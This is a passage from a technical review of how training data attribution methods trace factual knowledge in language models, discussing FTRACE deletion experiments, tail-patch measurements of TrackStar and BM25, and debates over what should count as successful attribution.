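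Yu and colleagues did not reproduce the earlier result for TRAK. Removing the examples selected by TRAK as published caused a drop of 8 points, about the same as removing the labelled ones, and removing more examples did not increase the drop. The two TRAK figures are hard to compare, however, because Yu and colleagues used scores from one model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over ten, and averaging improved TRAK considerably in the original tests on image classifiers. The evidence that the labels miss examples that influence the model now comes mainly from the results for EK-FAC and the new loss.

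### Damage to other facts

The last column of the table shows that the deletions also affected related facts. Besides the 50 targets, the model had newly learned 5,797 facts that share a relation with one of them, such as other people's places of work. Deleting EK-FAC's choices with the new loss made the model lose about 23 of the 50 targets and about 800 of these related facts. Deleting the labelled proponents made it lose four or five targets and about 60 related facts. On the 2,590 newly learned facts with unrelated relations, no deletion changed accuracy by more than 4 points.

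Yu and colleagues explain that the top-ranked examples include both evidence for one fact and examples that teach what kind of answer a relation takes. They note that the best methods still hurt the 50 targets about three times as much as the related facts.

That ratio doesn't prove that the methods found sources specific to each target. Suppose a target has the answer "Frankfurt", and a method deletes hundreds of sentences in which the model had to fill in "Frankfurt". The model then becomes less likely to give that answer for anyone. This fully affects the target, but most of the related facts have other answers, so their average hardly changes. Comparing related facts that share an answer with a target against those that don't would show how much of the loss comes from this effect, and would need no further training.

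A large drop after deletion is therefore not enough to show that a method traces facts well, since the method could cause it by deleting sentences that teach a relation in general. Subtracting the drop on related facts reduces BM25's 15 points to about 13, and the 23 points for dot products with the new loss to about 15.

### One extra training step

Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for every deletion would cost far too much, so Chang and colleagues measured the effect of adding a passage instead. They call this a tail-patch. Starting from the finished model $\theta$, they take one more training step on a single passage $z$, with the same settings as in pretraining, and record how much the probability of the answer $a$ to query $q$ changes:

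$$\Delta(z,q)=p_{\theta'(z)}(a\mid q)-p_{\theta}(a\mid q)$$

Here $\theta'(z)$ is the model after the extra step. They repeat this from the same starting point for each of a method's top ten passages, then average over the passages and all 5,415 queries.

| Passages from | T-REx sentences, top ten | T-REx sentences, top one | C4, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | +0.52% | +0.89% | – |
| BM25 | +0.41% | +0.81% | +0.83% |
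| Gecko | +0.31% | +0.94% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | +0.90% | +1.90% | +2.11% |

TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than the labelled sentences that state the fact did, and this held for all three wordings of the queries. However, TrackStar was much worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state the fact.

This measure somewhat favors gradient methods, because TrackStar computes its scores from the gradients of the finished model and a tail-patch moves that same model roughly along the passage's gradient. But this can't explain all of TrackStar's advantage. The plain dot product is closest to the formula for a single training step, yet its passages scored only +0.35% on the T-REx sentences and, with the optimizer correction, +0.04% on C4. The measure doesn't test whether a passage is specific to one fact, yet the normalization and the correction for shared templates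 still raised tail-patch scores, so Chang and colleagues conclude that these changes remove noise. Without such a test, a passage that makes "English" more likely after every prompt about languages can score well, and the measure would not detect the kind of side damage that Yu and colleagues found.

A tail-patch also measures what a passage would do to the finished model, which can differ from what it did during training. A model learns little more from a sentence it has already absorbed. On facts the model got right, labelled sentences scored +0.32%, less than half of the +0.69% for TrackStar's passages. On facts it got wrong, they scored +1.10%, over three quarters of TrackStar's +1.42%. The labelled sentences probably scored low partly because the model had already learned some of the facts.

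TrackStar's retrieval scores rise with model size and training. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the passages that influence a model overlap more with those that state the fact as models become more capable. The scores could also rise because larger models give cleaner gradients, and retrieval scores alone can't rule this out. If Chang and colleagues are right, the deletion results may not apply to larger models, because they come from mT5-small, which has only 300 million parameters.

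### Why the facts survive

The answer key may have missed sentences that state the fact, and the model could still learn it from them. The T-REx matching does miss many statements, but FTRACE limits how much those can help because each training example is a single sentence. The model can't learn anything about Curie from "She was born in Warsaw," for example. A useful unlabelled sentence would usually have to name the subject, and BM25 is good at finding rare names. About a quarter of the examples that BM25 chose were not labelled proponents, yet deleting its choices hurt the model's performance at most slightly more than deleting the labelled ones. Park and colleagues also doubt that labelling errors alone could explain such a large gap between TRAK and the labels.

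Sentences can help without stating the fact, though. A sentence that calls Curie a Polish-born physicist, for example, makes Warsaw a better guess for her birthplace without mentioning it. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a model trained on English, using Persian text from which they had removed 500 facts. In one version they deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object, counting all known spellings. For Einstein's field of work, this meant two Persian forms of "Einstein" and five of "physics", or ten pairs. They found that this did not remove all the signal about a fact, so in a stricter version they deleted every sentence that named the subject. FTRACE's labels cover less than either deletion, so deleting every sentence that names the subject would be a better test there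 too.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found something similar in pretraining. They picked facts that a model had learned between two checkpoints, edited the training documents from that interval which mentioned both of a fact's entities, and retrained from the earlier checkpoint. Their results support a causal link between these documents and learning the facts, but the documents did not fully explain what the model learned.

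A more likely explanation for much of the survival is that mT5 already had some of the knowledge from pretraining. FTRACE's original top-three filter can't fully exclude such facts, and the two deletion experiments used a looser filter that accepted any fact whose answer rose to first place from any lower rank. The tail-patch results for known and unknown facts fit this explanation, though they come from a different model. Neither team reports whether the surviving facts are mostly those whose answers the pretrained mT5 already ranked near the top, which would be a direct check.

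Inference from related facts is harder to assess. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) shows that it can matter in principle. The study tested whether a model could still predict facts found in only one Wikipedia article after being retrained without that article. It could for some, which the paper calls "inferred facts". This test is easier than FTRACE's because the model only has to assign the correct answer a higher probability than a set of plausible wrong ones. The model may also pass by guessing from a name. On FTRACE, the sentences BM25 selects probably include many that would support an inference about a named subject, such as one placing Obama's birth in Honolulu. They would be less likely to include a chain of sentences like the one that links the largest pyramid to Egypt through Giza. No experiment on FTRACE has isolated such chains.

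The evidence for learned answer patterns is more direct. The deletions that made the model lose the most target facts also made it lose many other facts of the same relations, while leaving unrelated relations nearly intact. Chang and colleagues found a related pattern in C4, where 62% of the passages that TrackStar retrieved contained at least part of the answer's name, whether or not they stated the fact. Oji and colleagues show that such associations can make a model seem to know a fact. Their model often chose the right answer when the wrong answers were random, but not when they were similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian person. FTRACE doesn't offer a short list of answers, but a model can still use a name or a profession to narrow down the possibilities.

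Earlier knowledge and answer patterns are compatible explanations. If mT5 had partly learned a fact before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning mainly taught it how to complete that kind of sentence, deleting the labelled sentences would do little harm. Deleting examples that teach the pattern would do much more harm, and would also lower accuracy on related facts. The results match this, but nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes.

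### What should count as success?

Park and colleagues take the deletion results to mean that the labels are the wrong target for a method meant to explain a model's behavior. Yu and colleagues agree that most of the examples that matter to the retrained model are not the labelled ones.

The labelled sentences may still have taught the model something, even though it didn't need them. If the model could have learned a fact from either pretraining or the labelled sentences, removing one source would leave its answer unchanged. Nadkarni and colleagues similarly say that a cause need not be the only one, and that a causal effect can exist without accuracy falling to zero. Testing whether the labelled sentences are enough by themselves requires starting with a model that has never encountered the fact. Benchmarks with invented facts do this, and their labelled documents clearly teach the model.

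Akyürek and colleagues defend the labels as a test of one thing attribution methods are supposed to do. That defense still holds for finding passages that state a fact, and no deletion experiment can undermine it. But they also say their benchmark differs from ordinary text search because the goal is to find examples that *caused* a particular model's prediction. The deletion results are strong evidence against that claim for the real facts in FTRACE-TREx.

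In a November 2026 position paper, Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about what to train on, so neither the labels nor deletion would be the final test. They consider only how data shapes a model, not the search for sources that support an output. They separate the effects of deleting a document, giving it slightly more weight, and changing the whole mixture of training data, and warn that an estimate of one doesn't establish the others. By this reasoning, a deletion test and a tail-patch could rank the same methods differently without either being wrong.

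They also give the example of a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, in which deleting the 10% of documents that seemed to contribute most to a model's toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Penalizing small clusters of influential tokens during training reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. Deleting whole documents can therefore have little effect even when the scores contain useful information, because a document can be too large a unit. This is less of a concern for FTRACE, whose examples are single sentences.

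In the test that Matlin and colleagues propose, researchers use attribution to discover which properties make training data useful, turn those properties into rules for selecting data, and apply the rules to a new corpus. The rules would have to outperform less compute-intensive selection methods at the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rules. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if the rules don't do this. They report no experiments of their own. Even a clear success would be weak evidence that a method can find the source of a single claim, because a selection rule can work well on average while the ranking for any one fact is poor.
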